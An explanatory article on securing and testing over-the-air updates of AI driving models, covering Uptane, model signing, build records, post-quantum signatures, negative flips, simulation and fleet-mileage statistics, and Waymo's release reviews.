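The best-known answer is Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicle software that grew out of The Update Framework (TUF), a design for protecting software repositories such as the Python Package Index. TUF's designers assumed that break-ins would happen and tried to limit the damage. They divided signing between several roles, allowed a role to require several signatures, provided a way to revoke stolen keys, and kept the most important keys offline. Kuppusamy's team adapted this design to cars, which contain dozens of ECUs, some of them very slow, from different suppliers.

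The latest release of Uptane is 2.1.0. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) describes Uptane as the likely industry standard and reports that developers are building it into Automotive Grade Linux, which Toyota, Ford and Mercedes use. That does not show how many cars on the road use Uptane to check their updates.

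Uptane uses two repositories. The Image repository holds every file that the carmaker has approved. People run it, sign its file lists with offline keys, and typically change it every two weeks or every month. The Director repository is an automated service that chooses files for each car and keeps a database of the ECUs in every vehicle. Its keys have to stay online because it signs new instructions whenever a car requests them. A car should install a file only if the Image repository lists it and the Director has selected it for that car.

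Each repository publishes four kinds of signed metadata, which are small files describing the updates. Uptane's deployment guide suggests how to protect the keys:

| Metadata | What it contains | Image repository keys | Director keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, 5 of 8 | Offline, 5 of 8 |
| Targets | Each file's name, length and hash | Offline, 3 of 4 | Online, 1 |
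| Snapshot | The current version number of every Targets file | Online or offline, 1 of 2 | Online, 1 |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest Snapshot | Online or offline, 1 of 2 | Online, 1 |

If a thief has a probability $p$ of stealing any one key, and the thefts are independent, the probability of getting at least $t$ of $n$ keys is

$$P = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

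If $p$ is 1 percent, a thief gets three of four keys about once in 250,000 cases. Requiring only one of two keys protects against losing a key, but it raises the risk of theft from 1 percent to nearly 2 percent. These figures assume that each key is stolen independently, which is optimistic because one dishonest administrator or one burgled office could expose several keys. A threshold would not protect the Director's online keys, because anyone who breaks into the server can use all of them.

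All metadata has a version number and an expiry date. Root metadata might last a year, and the Director's other metadata a day. Expiry works only if the car knows the time. An attacker could set the car's clock back to make old metadata appear current, or forward to make all metadata appear expired. Uptane therefore requires a secure source of time, such as an authenticated internet time service. Its guide advises against GPS because attackers can imitate the civilian signal.

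### A new perception model for one car

Suppose a carmaker wants to replace version 7 of a perception model with version 8. Under Uptane, one car would get it as follows:

1. Engineers compile version 8 for the car's accelerator and calculate its hash. Three of the four people with Targets keys sign an entry containing the file's name, length, hash and hardware type, and a release counter of 8. The carmaker uploads the file and the entry to the Image repository.
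2. The car's Primary, an ECU that fetches updates for the others, sends the Director a signed list of the software on every ECU.
3. The Director compares the list with its database and works out that version 8 suits this car. It signs new Targets, Snapshot and Timestamp metadata, which assigns the file to the driving computer by serial number.
4. The Primary gets the time and checks the Director's Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets metadata, in that order. It does the same for the Image repository and then compares the two entries for version 8.
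5. The Primary downloads the model, stopping at the stated length, and checks its hash.
6. The driving computer is a Secondary, an ECU that gets its updates through a Primary. It repeats the checks itself, so a compromised Primary can't simply hand it a false file.
7. After installing version 8, the driving computer signs a report of what it now has, and the Primary passes this to the Director.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | What stops it |
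|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary software | An altered model | Its hash differs from the signed one |
| Rollback | Version 6, with its original signatures | Lower version numbers and a lower release counter |
| Freeze | Old metadata, with version 7 as the latest | The metadata expires, within a day in the guide's example |
| Mix-and-match | Version 8 with software it can't work with | The Director's compatibility check, and the version numbers in the Snapshot |
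| Wrong hardware | Version 8 compiled for another chip | The hardware type doesn't match |
| Endless data | A file that never ends, to fill the storage | The download stops at the signed length |
| Slow retrieval | The real file, extremely slowly | The ECU measures the speed and can alert the Director |

An attacker who jams the connection can still block version 8. The expiry dates let the car detect that its information is out of date, but it has to keep using version 7.

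The rollback check also restricts the carmaker. To revert to version 7 after a fault, the carmaker has to release the old model again with a higher counter value.

### What a stolen key is worth

The damage from a theft depends on whether an ECU performs full verification, as in the example, or partial verification. With partial verification, an ECU checks the time and the Director's Targets metadata but nothing from the Image repository. Uptane allows partial verification for Secondaries that are too slow to check more than one signature.

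| Stolen | Against full verification | Against partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Director's online keys | Withhold updates or install approved files that don't work together | Install any software, given access to the car's internal network |
| Image repository's Targets keys | Approve malicious software, which the Director would still have to select | Nothing directly |
| One supplier's key | Sign malicious software for that supplier's ECUs, which both repositories would still have to distribute | Nothing directly |
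| Both repositories' Targets, Snapshot and Timestamp keys | Install any software | Install any software |
| Time service's key | Block updates or prolong a freeze | The same |
| One ECU's own key | Send false reports about that ECU and read updates encrypted for it | The same |

Partial verification brings back the original problem of relying on one signature from one online server. The Primary still performs every check, so a thief with the Director's key also has to get past the Primary, for example by sending messages directly on the car's internal wiring. The driving computer is fast enough for full verification and should always use it. But a small ECU that controls the brakes might not be fast enough, and an attacker who can replace its software may not need to tamper with the driving model.

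The Image repository's offline keys are harder to steal, but their theft is more serious. The deployment guide warns that an attacker who controls this repository could tamper with files undetected. The Director is meant to provide a second barrier, but it may copy file details from the Image repository automatically, in which case it would also select the malicious file.

Recovering from the theft of a signing key is expensive. The holders of the Root keys can replace the other keys, and ECUs with full verification can receive the change by radio, but ECUs with partial verification have no secure way to do so. Even for full verification, the guide recommends calling cars in to a dealership after a key is stolen, because the carmaker can't be sure who is responding over the radio connection.

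### Flaws in the design and in its use

Lorch and colleagues tested a mathematical model of the version 2.1 design. They combined eight security properties with nine kinds of attacker, and software searched each of the 72 combinations for a sequence of messages that would break the property. The search finished for 69 combinations. It found all five known weaknesses and six new ones, which could let attackers block updates or make a car install the wrong updates. For 14 combinations, it proved that no attack exists within the model.

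The study focused on Secondaries with partial verification, so its results apply less directly to a driving computer that makes every check. Uptane's standards body acknowledged the findings and suggested changes to its documents. Version 2.1.0 is still the latest release, so a carmaker should check its own system for the listed flaws rather than assume the standard has fixed them.

A sound design also fails if programmers leave parts of it out. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study that tested theoretical attacks on real hardware. Uptane's defences worked, but an implementation that omitted checks such as expiry dates allowed freeze attacks. Hagen and colleagues, one of whom works at Volvo, analysed another design, UniSUF, which creates a separate update file for each vehicle. They proved by computer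 that UniSUF's design keeps updates secret, authentic and current. The proof doesn't cover the code that a carmaker would write from that design.

### What changes when the file is a model

An AI model is often much larger than other car software. A model with seven billion 4-bit weights is 3.5 gigabytes, which takes 23 minutes to download at 20 megabits a second. If the car has only one hash for the whole file, it can't detect a damaged or altered byte until the download finishes. A carmaker could instead hash each one-megabyte block and sign the list of about 3,500 hashes, which takes up only 112 kilobytes. The car could then reject a bad block as soon as it arrives.

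Uptane also allows delta updates, which contain only the parts of a file that changed. These work well for ordinary programs, but retraining a network usually changes nearly every weight. A small LoRA correction would mean much less data to send, provided that the compiled model keeps it separate from the main weights. If the compiler merges them, most of the file changes again.

Each type of accelerator needs its own compiled version of a model. A file built by TensorRT normally runs only on the type of GPU and the version of TensorRT it was built for. With three generations of driving computer, four models and two TensorRT versions in use, a carmaker would have 24 files to test, hash and sign. It could instead send each model uncompiled and let the car compile it, but the signature would then cover only the compiler's input, not the compiled file that the car runs.

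Models also depend on calibration, the measurements of exactly where each camera points. Suppose a system estimates the distance $d$ to an object on a flat road from the camera's height $h$ and the angle $\theta$ below the horizon at which the object meets the ground:

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, an object 50 metres away appears 1.6 degrees below the horizon. If the system's value for the camera angle is off by half a degree, it may place the object at 73 metres. A new model designed for calibration data in a different form could make this kind of error without crashing, even though all the update's signatures were valid.

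Uptane requires the Director to account for dependencies between files but leaves the method to the carmaker. The carmaker therefore has to record which runtime and calibration format each model needs. Packing the model, its runtime and the code that prepares its images into one signed file avoids having to match them separately, but makes the download larger. Calibration values have to stay separate because they differ from car to car.

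### Records of how the model was made

Uptane protects a file from the moment it is signed. Its scope explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build software. For example, according to Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware level malware*, Kaspersky concluded that the Android malware *Keenadu* entered devices' firmware during the build, not through a compromised update server.

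Machine learning adds its own risk because much of its software is written in Python and uses many outside packages, which can be malicious. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study that found 4,669 malicious package files in the main Python repository. The paper recommends tracking where each component came from, for example with a software bill of materials, a list of everything a program contains.

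Model signing covers one part of this chain. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. A carmaker that starts from a public model can use such a signature to check that it received what the publisher released. But the signature no longer matches after the carmaker retrains, quantizes or compiles the model, since each step changes the weights or the file.

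Build records can connect these steps. With in-toto, a system that Uptane's standard recommends as a companion, whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. For version 8, the records would cover the steps from training data to trained weights, then to quantized weights, then to the compiled artefact. A checker confirms that the output of each step is the input of the next and that the right person or machine signed each record. If an attacker swapped the weights between training and compilation, the hashes would not match and the check would fail.

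The training-set hash in these records identifies the data but doesn't show that it is free of poisoned examples. With ordinary software, a second team can sometimes repeat the build and check that the files match. But training on GPUs rarely produces identical weights twice, so a carmaker has to trust whoever signed the record of the training step.

Scudo, an extension to Uptane, adds in-toto's records to the update process. The Uptane community has approved it, but Uptane version 2.1.0 describes it only as a possible future recommendation. There seems to be little public evidence of how many carmakers sign their models separately or keep such records.

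### Signatures for a car that lasts 20 years

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate a private key from the matching public key in RSA and elliptic-curve signature schemes, which Uptane's standard gives as examples. Anyone with such a computer could then sign updates for any car that still accepted those signatures. NIST, the US standards institute, published two replacements, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. Its draft transition plan of November 2024 would disallow RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, when many cars sold in 2026 will still be on the road.

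The new signatures are larger. A common elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, a mid-strength ML-DSA signature is 3,309, and the smallest standard SLH-DSA signature is 7,856. The added size is negligible beside a model of several gigabytes, but it matters on the slowest wiring in a car, which carries 20 kilobits a second. Sending the signature alone would take 1.3 seconds for ML-DSA and 3.1 seconds for SLH-DSA, compared with 0.03 seconds for the elliptic-curve signature. Root metadata with eight ML-DSA keys and five signatures would need at least 32 kilobytes, so carmakers may have to raise their metadata size limits.

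Uptane lets the carmaker choose the signature scheme, so the new schemes are allowed but not required. To switch a car already sold, the carmaker could first send software that can check the new signatures, then send Root metadata that introduces the new keys and is signed with the old ones. Secure boot is harder to change because its first program is permanent. If that program can check only elliptic-curve signatures, the car will depend on them until someone replaces the chip.

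### Malware from a legitimate updater

Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car* describes how a car's updater installed malware. In June 2026 the security company noticed an Android app that had no screen or icon and was not disguised as anything useful. Kaspersky traced the app to head units running software from DoFun, a Chinese company. DoFun's website claims more than 30 million vehicle owners as users, according to Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road*, but neither report estimates how many units were infected.

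DoFun's head units have a legitimate system app called TWCore, which collects usage data and installs updates. A server sends TWCore a list of apps to download, which can include apps the unit has never had. In every case Kaspersky observed, TWCore had installed the malware without any action by the driver.

The first app, JarService, unpacked a second program, which downloaded a third. By default, the third contacted the attackers' server every 90 minutes and sent details such as the device model and the name of its Wi-Fi network. The attackers could command it to open web pages, fake clicks on advertisements and run further code. They used it to install a module called zhima, which turned the head unit into a proxy, so other people's internet traffic could pass through the car's connection and appear to come from it. Kaspersky attributes the operation with high confidence to the MoYu Group,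 which has links to BADBOX, a large network of hijacked Android devices. It also found connections to two companies that sell proxy services.

Kaspersky does not explain how the attackers got into the update channel, but *How BADBOX-Linked Malware Turned Automotive Head Units into Proxy Nodes*, by the car security company VicOne, gives a partial explanation. VicOne took apart a version of TWCore and found that all units shared the same built-in login details for the message server. The messages were neither encrypted nor signed, and one broadcast could reach the whole fleet. TWCore did not check the identity of the server it downloaded from. It checked each file against an MD5 hash, which can reveal a damaged download but not who made the file. VicOne concluded that the attackers needed no previously unknown software flaw.

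Anyone with the shared login might therefore have been able to order an installation and point the units to their own server. But the three download addresses that Kaspersky published are on the same domain as DoFun's updater. This suggests that the attackers could also place files in DoFun's storage, perhaps through a stolen account, a compromised server or someone inside the company. The addresses contain dates from November 2024, June 2025 and June 2026. If these are upload dates, the malware was available there for 19 months. DoFun told Kaspersky that it had fixed the problems.

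The malware probably slowed drivers' screens and connections. ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026) describes its purpose as advertising fraud and a proxy network, not control of the vehicle, and neither Kaspersky nor VicOne reports that it reached steering, brakes or a driving model. However, the attackers could have sent other code, and some head units control certain vehicle functions.

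### Would Uptane have stopped it?

Uptane would have blocked an attacker who had only the shared login, because a head unit that followed the standard would ignore an unsigned instruction, whoever sent it. Uptane would also have helped if the attackers had taken over DoFun's online servers completely. They could have signed instructions with the Director's keys, but the head unit would have rejected JarService because it had no matching entry signed with the Image repository's offline keys.

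This protection depends on DoFun keeping those keys offline. A company that sends out new apps every few days may find it tiresome to fetch the keys from a safe each time, but leaving a copy on the server would undo the separation. Uptane would not have helped if an employee with signing rights had approved JarService, or if DoFun had accepted it from a business partner as an ordinary app. Nobody outside has established which of these happened, so we can say only that Uptane would have blocked the routes VicOne found.

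The car's checks don't test how a model behaves, so an honest mistake by the carmaker would get through just as a dishonest approval would. Suppose version 8 of the perception model fails to detect cyclists in heavy rain. Three people have signed its entry, the two repositories agree, the hash matches and nothing has expired, so the car installs it.

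## How can a new model be tested before cars install it?

The carmaker has to discover that version 8 misses cyclists in heavy rain before anyone signs that version. With ordinary code, if a programmer changes one function, engineers can use software tools to list the functions that call it and rerun the tests for those. The list can be long. *Lifecycle Management of Automotive Safety-Critical Over the Air Updates* (Guissouma, Hohl and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of about three million functions in Volvo's source code, called from about 30 million places. Still, code outside the list should work as it did before.

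Retraining a network can change every weight, and most weights affect the output for almost every image. An engineer who retrains a model to recognise a new kind of scooter can't point to the part that handles cyclists and show that it hasn't changed. Any behaviour may have changed, so engineers have to run the model to find out.

A new model can also affect other software in the car. *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) gives the example of a new pedestrian classifier that changes the timing of messages to the planning software, which could then choose a different path.

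### Better on average, worse in some cases

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measure how common such cases are with the negative-flip rate (NFR):

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

Suppose a carmaker tests two perception models on a million camera frames. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent, and 2 percent of the frames become newly wrong:

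| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 930,000 | 20,000 | 950,000 |
| Old model wrong | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 960,000 | 40,000 | 1,000,000 |

The new model makes 10,000 fewer errors than the old one, but 20,000 of its 40,000 errors are on cases the old model got right. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022), a paper on language models, divides the rate of these new errors, called the negative-flip rate, by the new model's total error rate. Here the result is one half, so the update caused half of the new model's errors.

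The danger depends on how the 20,000 frames are distributed. At 30 frames a second, they add up to 11 minutes in about nine hours of driving. If they are isolated, software that follows objects from frame to frame can probably bridge the gaps. If 60 come in a row, the car fails to detect a cyclist for two seconds. A carmaker therefore needs to count flips by encounter as well as by frame, and to treat a missed pedestrian as worse than a missed parked car. An end-to-end model has no single right answer for each frame, so a negative flip could instead be a simulated scenario that the old model drove safely but the new one crashes in.

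Negative flips occur even when engineers don't deliberately change anything. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in the random weights they started from. Both were right 78.3 percent of the time, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other makes 5.2 percent of the images newly wrong without improving accuracy. A large improvement doesn't prevent negative flips either. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 produced a negative-flip rate of 3 percent.

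According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), flips are most likely when the new model must recognise additional categories. More categories can shrink the margin between the right answer and the others, so that a small shift can overturn even an answer the old model gave with confidence. Engineers therefore can't limit their tests to cases where the old model had low confidence.

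An update can also make a model less resistant to some attacks. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes cases in which the new model still classifies an image correctly, but an attacker can now fool it with a small change that didn't fool the old model. A carmaker that retrains a model to resist one kind of doctored sign should repeat its tests with the other kinds.

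### Training a model to keep what the old one got right

Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. Simple imitation would reduce negative flips, but it would also teach the new model the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore developed focal distillation, which makes the imitation stronger where the old model was right. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i (\alpha + \beta c_i)\,\lVert z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

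Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and $z_i$ stands for a model's raw scores for image $i$. $c_i$ is 1 if the old model classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. The settings $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine the size of the penalty for departing from the old model.

They trained the same type of network twice on ImageNet and compared several ways of training the second version:

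| Method | New model's error rate | Negative-flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% |

On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, focal distillation reduced negative flips from 3,220 to 1,175 but added about 90 errors overall. Giving extra weight to images the old model got right is less reliable. On a second collection, of plants and animals, this weighting raised the negative-flip rate from 7.77 to 11.07 percent.

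An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, so that their individual quirks partly cancel out. Both the old and the new model were ensembles, each with about 16 times as many weights as a single network. A car's computer would struggle to run that many networks in time, so focal distillation is more practical. Focal distillation's rate of 2.35 percent would still mean 23,500 newly wrong frames in a million. These figures come from sorting photographs, so a model that has to locate moving objects might do better or worse.

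### Tests without a car

Training can make flips rarer, but the carmaker still has to find the ones that remain. Engineers usually start by running the old and new models on a fixed set of labelled cases, so that they can count the flips exactly and look at each one.

Average accuracy over the whole test set can hide a serious fault. If cyclists in heavy rain appear in 100 of a million frames, a model that misses all 100 loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Engineers can catch such faults by sorting the cases by scenario and setting a pass mark for each group, but small groups give weak evidence. A model that gets all 100 right could still fail in up to 3 percent of such cases, at 95 percent confidence. The test set also contains only situations that somebody thought to collect, and it becomes less informative if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

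Replay runs the new model on sensor recordings from earlier drives. It suits perception well because the model's decisions don't affect which objects appear in the recording. In unstaged traffic, it can reveal objects the model misses, sudden changes in its output between frames, and differences from the old model.

Replay can't show what would have happened if the car had driven differently. Suppose the recorded car kept a steady speed, but the new model brakes at 3 metres per second squared. After two seconds the car would be 6 metres behind its recorded position, and the recorded images would no longer match what its cameras would capture. The recording also can't show whether the driver behind would have braked or hit the car.

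In closed-loop simulation, the model's decisions move a simulated car, and the simulator calculates the next sensor readings and the responses of other road users. Engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times with small variations, including situations that would be unethical to stage. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, tests each candidate release in a set of conflict scenarios and counts the collisions and serious injuries. One benchmark is a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict.

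To turn such results into an estimate of risk, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) combines three quantities for each scenario $s$:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_s \text{exposure}_s \times P(\text{crash} \mid s) \times \text{severity}_s$$

The simulator estimates the probability of a crash in a given scenario, but exposure, meaning how often the scenario occurs, has to come from real traffic data. If cyclists swerve twice as often as the carmaker assumed, the true risk from that scenario is twice the estimate. The crash probability would also be too low if simulated pedestrians always stepped back in time. The total risk estimate omits the risk from any scenario that nobody has imagined.

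*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) reports that most statistical work on self-driving safety concerns miles driven, although the industry increasingly relies on scenarios. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million. There is no accepted method for converting simulated miles into an equivalent number of real miles.

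The number of tests is a difficulty because each update must be checked for every car variant it affects. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) addresses which tests to choose and in what order to run them.

### Testing the file the car will run

Tests of the trained model can miss faults that quantization or compilation introduces. To find these, engineers run the model in the form that cars will install, on the same type of driving computer, with the voice assistant and other programs running at the same time. They can compare its outputs with the trained model's and count flips, as they do between versions. They can also measure the slowest responses and check that the model fits in memory when the computer is busy.

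These tests can't reveal a mistake that the trained model and the artefact share. They are also slow, because a car's computer is built to process one car's data in real time. At that speed, a million simulated miles at 25 mph take 40,000 hours on one computer, or 17 days on 100 of them. A carmaker can run most of its simulation in a data centre and repeat some of it on the car's hardware, but it has to choose that part well. It should also record the artefact's hash with the results, so that the people who sign the file can confirm it is the one the engineers tested.

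### Watching from inside the car

In shadow mode, the new model runs in a car without controlling it, while the old model or a person drives. The car records the moments when the new model would have acted differently from the driver or the old model. Unlike a test set, shadow mode covers today's roads, dirty lenses and ageing cameras. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 30 miles a day, could run the model over three million miles daily, so it can find rare situations quickly.

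Shadow mode has the same weakness as replay. If the new model would have braked and the car didn't, engineers can't tell directly from the log whether braking would have prevented a crash or caused one. Comparing two models also misses the errors they share, such as when both fail to detect a cyclist. Shadow mode also requires room on the driving computer for a second model, and a large end-to-end network may not leave enough.

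In supervised driving, the new model finally controls the car, with a trained person ready to take over. This shows how other drivers respond to the car, and whether braking and steering that looked reasonable in simulation work on a wet road. But when the supervisor intervenes, the carmaker can't see what would have happened otherwise, which is what it most wants to know. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not necessarily show that braking was needed. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened from the logged data, and the result depends on how they model the other road users.

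When a safety monitor fails, the logs need to show whether it braked unnecessarily or didn't brake when it should have. Some logs record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

Companies often count disengagements, which occur when control passes from the software to the human supervisor. Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate is a poor measure of safety. A nervous supervisor intervenes unnecessarily, and an inattentive one may miss a danger that, by luck, causes no harm. Supervisors also tend to trust a system more as it improves, so they may become slower to notice its remaining mistakes. A company that must publish the rate has a reason to reduce interventions whether or not the car becomes safer.

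A falling failure rate is also weak evidence that the next release will be safe. After ten good updates have lowered the rate, the eleventh can still make the car more dangerous, and the trend will show this only after failures have begun.

After these stages, Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend sending the update to a small group of cars before the rest. Those cars use it on the road, so any remaining fault can hurt someone.

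### Why nobody can drive enough miles

Driving long enough without a fatal crash would, in principle, show that a model is at least as safe as human drivers. If the chance of a death is $p$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-p)^n$. To have 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below $p$, the carmaker needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

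In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. To estimate a death rate near the US rate to within 20 percent, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

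Fleets are much larger now than they were then. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, a rate at which 275 million miles would take about 69 weeks. It also reports that its driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026 in the five cities it analysed. But the 275-million-mile calculation assumes that the driving software never changes, and Waymo's cars used a succession of software versions over those miles.

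A new release sets the mile count back to zero. Guissouma and colleagues wrote in 2022 that carmakers usually issued releases every six months once a model was in production. In that time, a fleet the size of Waymo's would drive about 104 million miles. If nobody died, the carmaker could claim with 95 percent confidence only that the death rate was below 2.9 per 100 million miles, or 2.6 times the human rate. It would get this result only after cars had used the release for six months, when the next one was due.

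Testing for more common events takes fewer miles. The US rate of reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. Waymo's fleet could drive those in a week. However, a model that causes few minor injuries may still be worse in the rare situations where people die.

### How much of the old model's record still counts

The carmaker would need far fewer new miles if it could also count the old version's miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version that was tested. It says reusing earlier evidence is probably infeasible for machine learning, because engineers can't explain the models well enough to know what has stayed the same. At the other extreme, a carmaker could add the old miles to the new. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026),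 in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise existing practice for often choosing one of these extremes.

Zhao and colleagues worked out a compromise. The assessor states two beliefs as probabilities: $\theta$, the confidence before road testing that the old version met a strict engineering goal, and $\phi$, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. The method then finds the least favourable assumptions that fit those beliefs. After $n_A$ death-free miles with the old version and $n_B$ with the new, the confidence $C$ that the new version's death rate is no higher than $p$ is roughly

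$$C \approx \frac{\theta+\phi-1}{(\theta+\phi-1) + (1-\theta)\,e^{-p(n_A+n_B)} + (1-\phi)\,e^{-p n_B}}$$

The term with $1-\theta$ represents the possibility that both versions are unsafe, which becomes less plausible with miles driven on either version. The term with $1-\phi$ represents the possibility that the old version is excellent but the new one is unsafe. Only miles driven on the new version can reduce this term, because the old version's record is equally good whether or not the update introduced a fault.

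They set $\theta$ at 90 percent and the engineering goal at a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. On those assumptions, 69 million death-free miles would give 95 percent confidence that the old version was no worse than human drivers. The new version then needs:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further death-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
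| 80% | About 170 million |

Even a 1 percent doubt requires 19 million miles. At 80 percent, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the calculation assumes a strong belief in the old version's engineering, but only a weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse. An assessor with separate evidence that the new version met the engineering goal could justify fewer miles.

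The result therefore depends heavily on $\phi$, and there is no established way to measure it for a retrained network. A count of negative flips helps, but it doesn't translate directly into a probability that the car is less safe. A carmaker could instead estimate $\phi$ from its own past updates. If one in 20 had made the car less safe, $\phi$ would be about 95 percent, and the formula would require over 70 million new miles.

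Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied a similar method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter could replace about 120 in summer, and each additional winter scenario added less. They leave software changes to future work. Earlier evidence may well have to count for less after a model is retrained than after a change of season, because weather records can show that summer has fewer dangerous conditions, and a carmaker has no such records for its new weights.

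Partial reuse seems more reasonable than either extreme. The brakes, the sensors and a simple safety monitor beside the model have not changed. But the monitor's record still needs care. Zhao and colleagues note that a new model makes different mistakes, so the monitor has to catch situations that may be new to it.

### What companies publish about their release decisions

Waymo has published the most detailed account. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo staff, lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves a release. The criteria include cybersecurity, collision avoidance, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and the rate at which cars stop where they shouldn't. For predicted collisions, Waymo compares the new release with a human benchmark and with its own earlier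 releases.

The people responsible for each method write a report and recommend targets. A committee of senior managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The company sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target that the new model has missed. The board can also limit where the fleet drives with the release and for how many miles.

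Waymo uses data from earlier releases if they "remain behaviorally relevant", and how much it relies on them depends on what has changed. It doesn't publish a formula for this, and the paper gives none of the numerical targets. No criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom decides whether a release is approved, although single events have blocked releases in the past. The published criteria set no separate limit on negative flips, so a release could presumably pass with better totals and some newly dangerous cases if reviewers judged the remaining risk acceptable.

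The paper is good evidence of how Waymo organises its decisions. However, outsiders cannot check the company's claim that each release meets suitable targets, because they can see neither the targets nor the results. Some faults still get through the process. Bhattacharjee and Shi report that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 robotaxis in 2025 because their software could misjudge stationary objects such as chains and gates, which had led to low-speed collisions.

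Waymo reports that over the 270 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had. This suggests that its past decisions worked well overall, but Waymo describes such data as retrospective and assesses the readiness of a release separately. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see limits in the data, including that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents its ten principles for building AI as validated by its safety data, but the data can't show which of the principles, if any, led to fewer crashes.

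The truck companies Aurora and Gatik have also published frameworks for their safety arguments. Tesla does not seem to have published comparable release criteria for its driving software, so outsiders can't tell what test result would make it hold back an update. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready to deploy.

### Retraining from the cloud

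Some researchers want to update models much more often. *AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which cars continually send compressed video to the cloud, where a large network, called the oracle, labels the objects in the images. The system retrains the car's small network on these labels and sends it back to the car.

The oracle has 41 million weights and the car's model has 3.2 million. On an Nvidia Orin board, the oracle takes about 130 milliseconds per image and the car's model takes about 5. After the same training, the oracle had an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.23 for the car's model. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more objects with fewer false detections.

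Zhu and colleagues first trained both networks on Waymo's public driving images, then retrained the small one on a different collection, BDD100K. They divided the new images into four batches of about 9,000 and updated the model after each. Its average precision for cars rose from 0.6 percent to nearly 60 percent. Choosing images in which an object appeared or disappeared worked better than choosing them at regular intervals, because the model learned little from similar images. The team also tried the system on a small autonomous shuttle, where the model's validation loss, which measures error on images kept out of training, fell as retraining continued.

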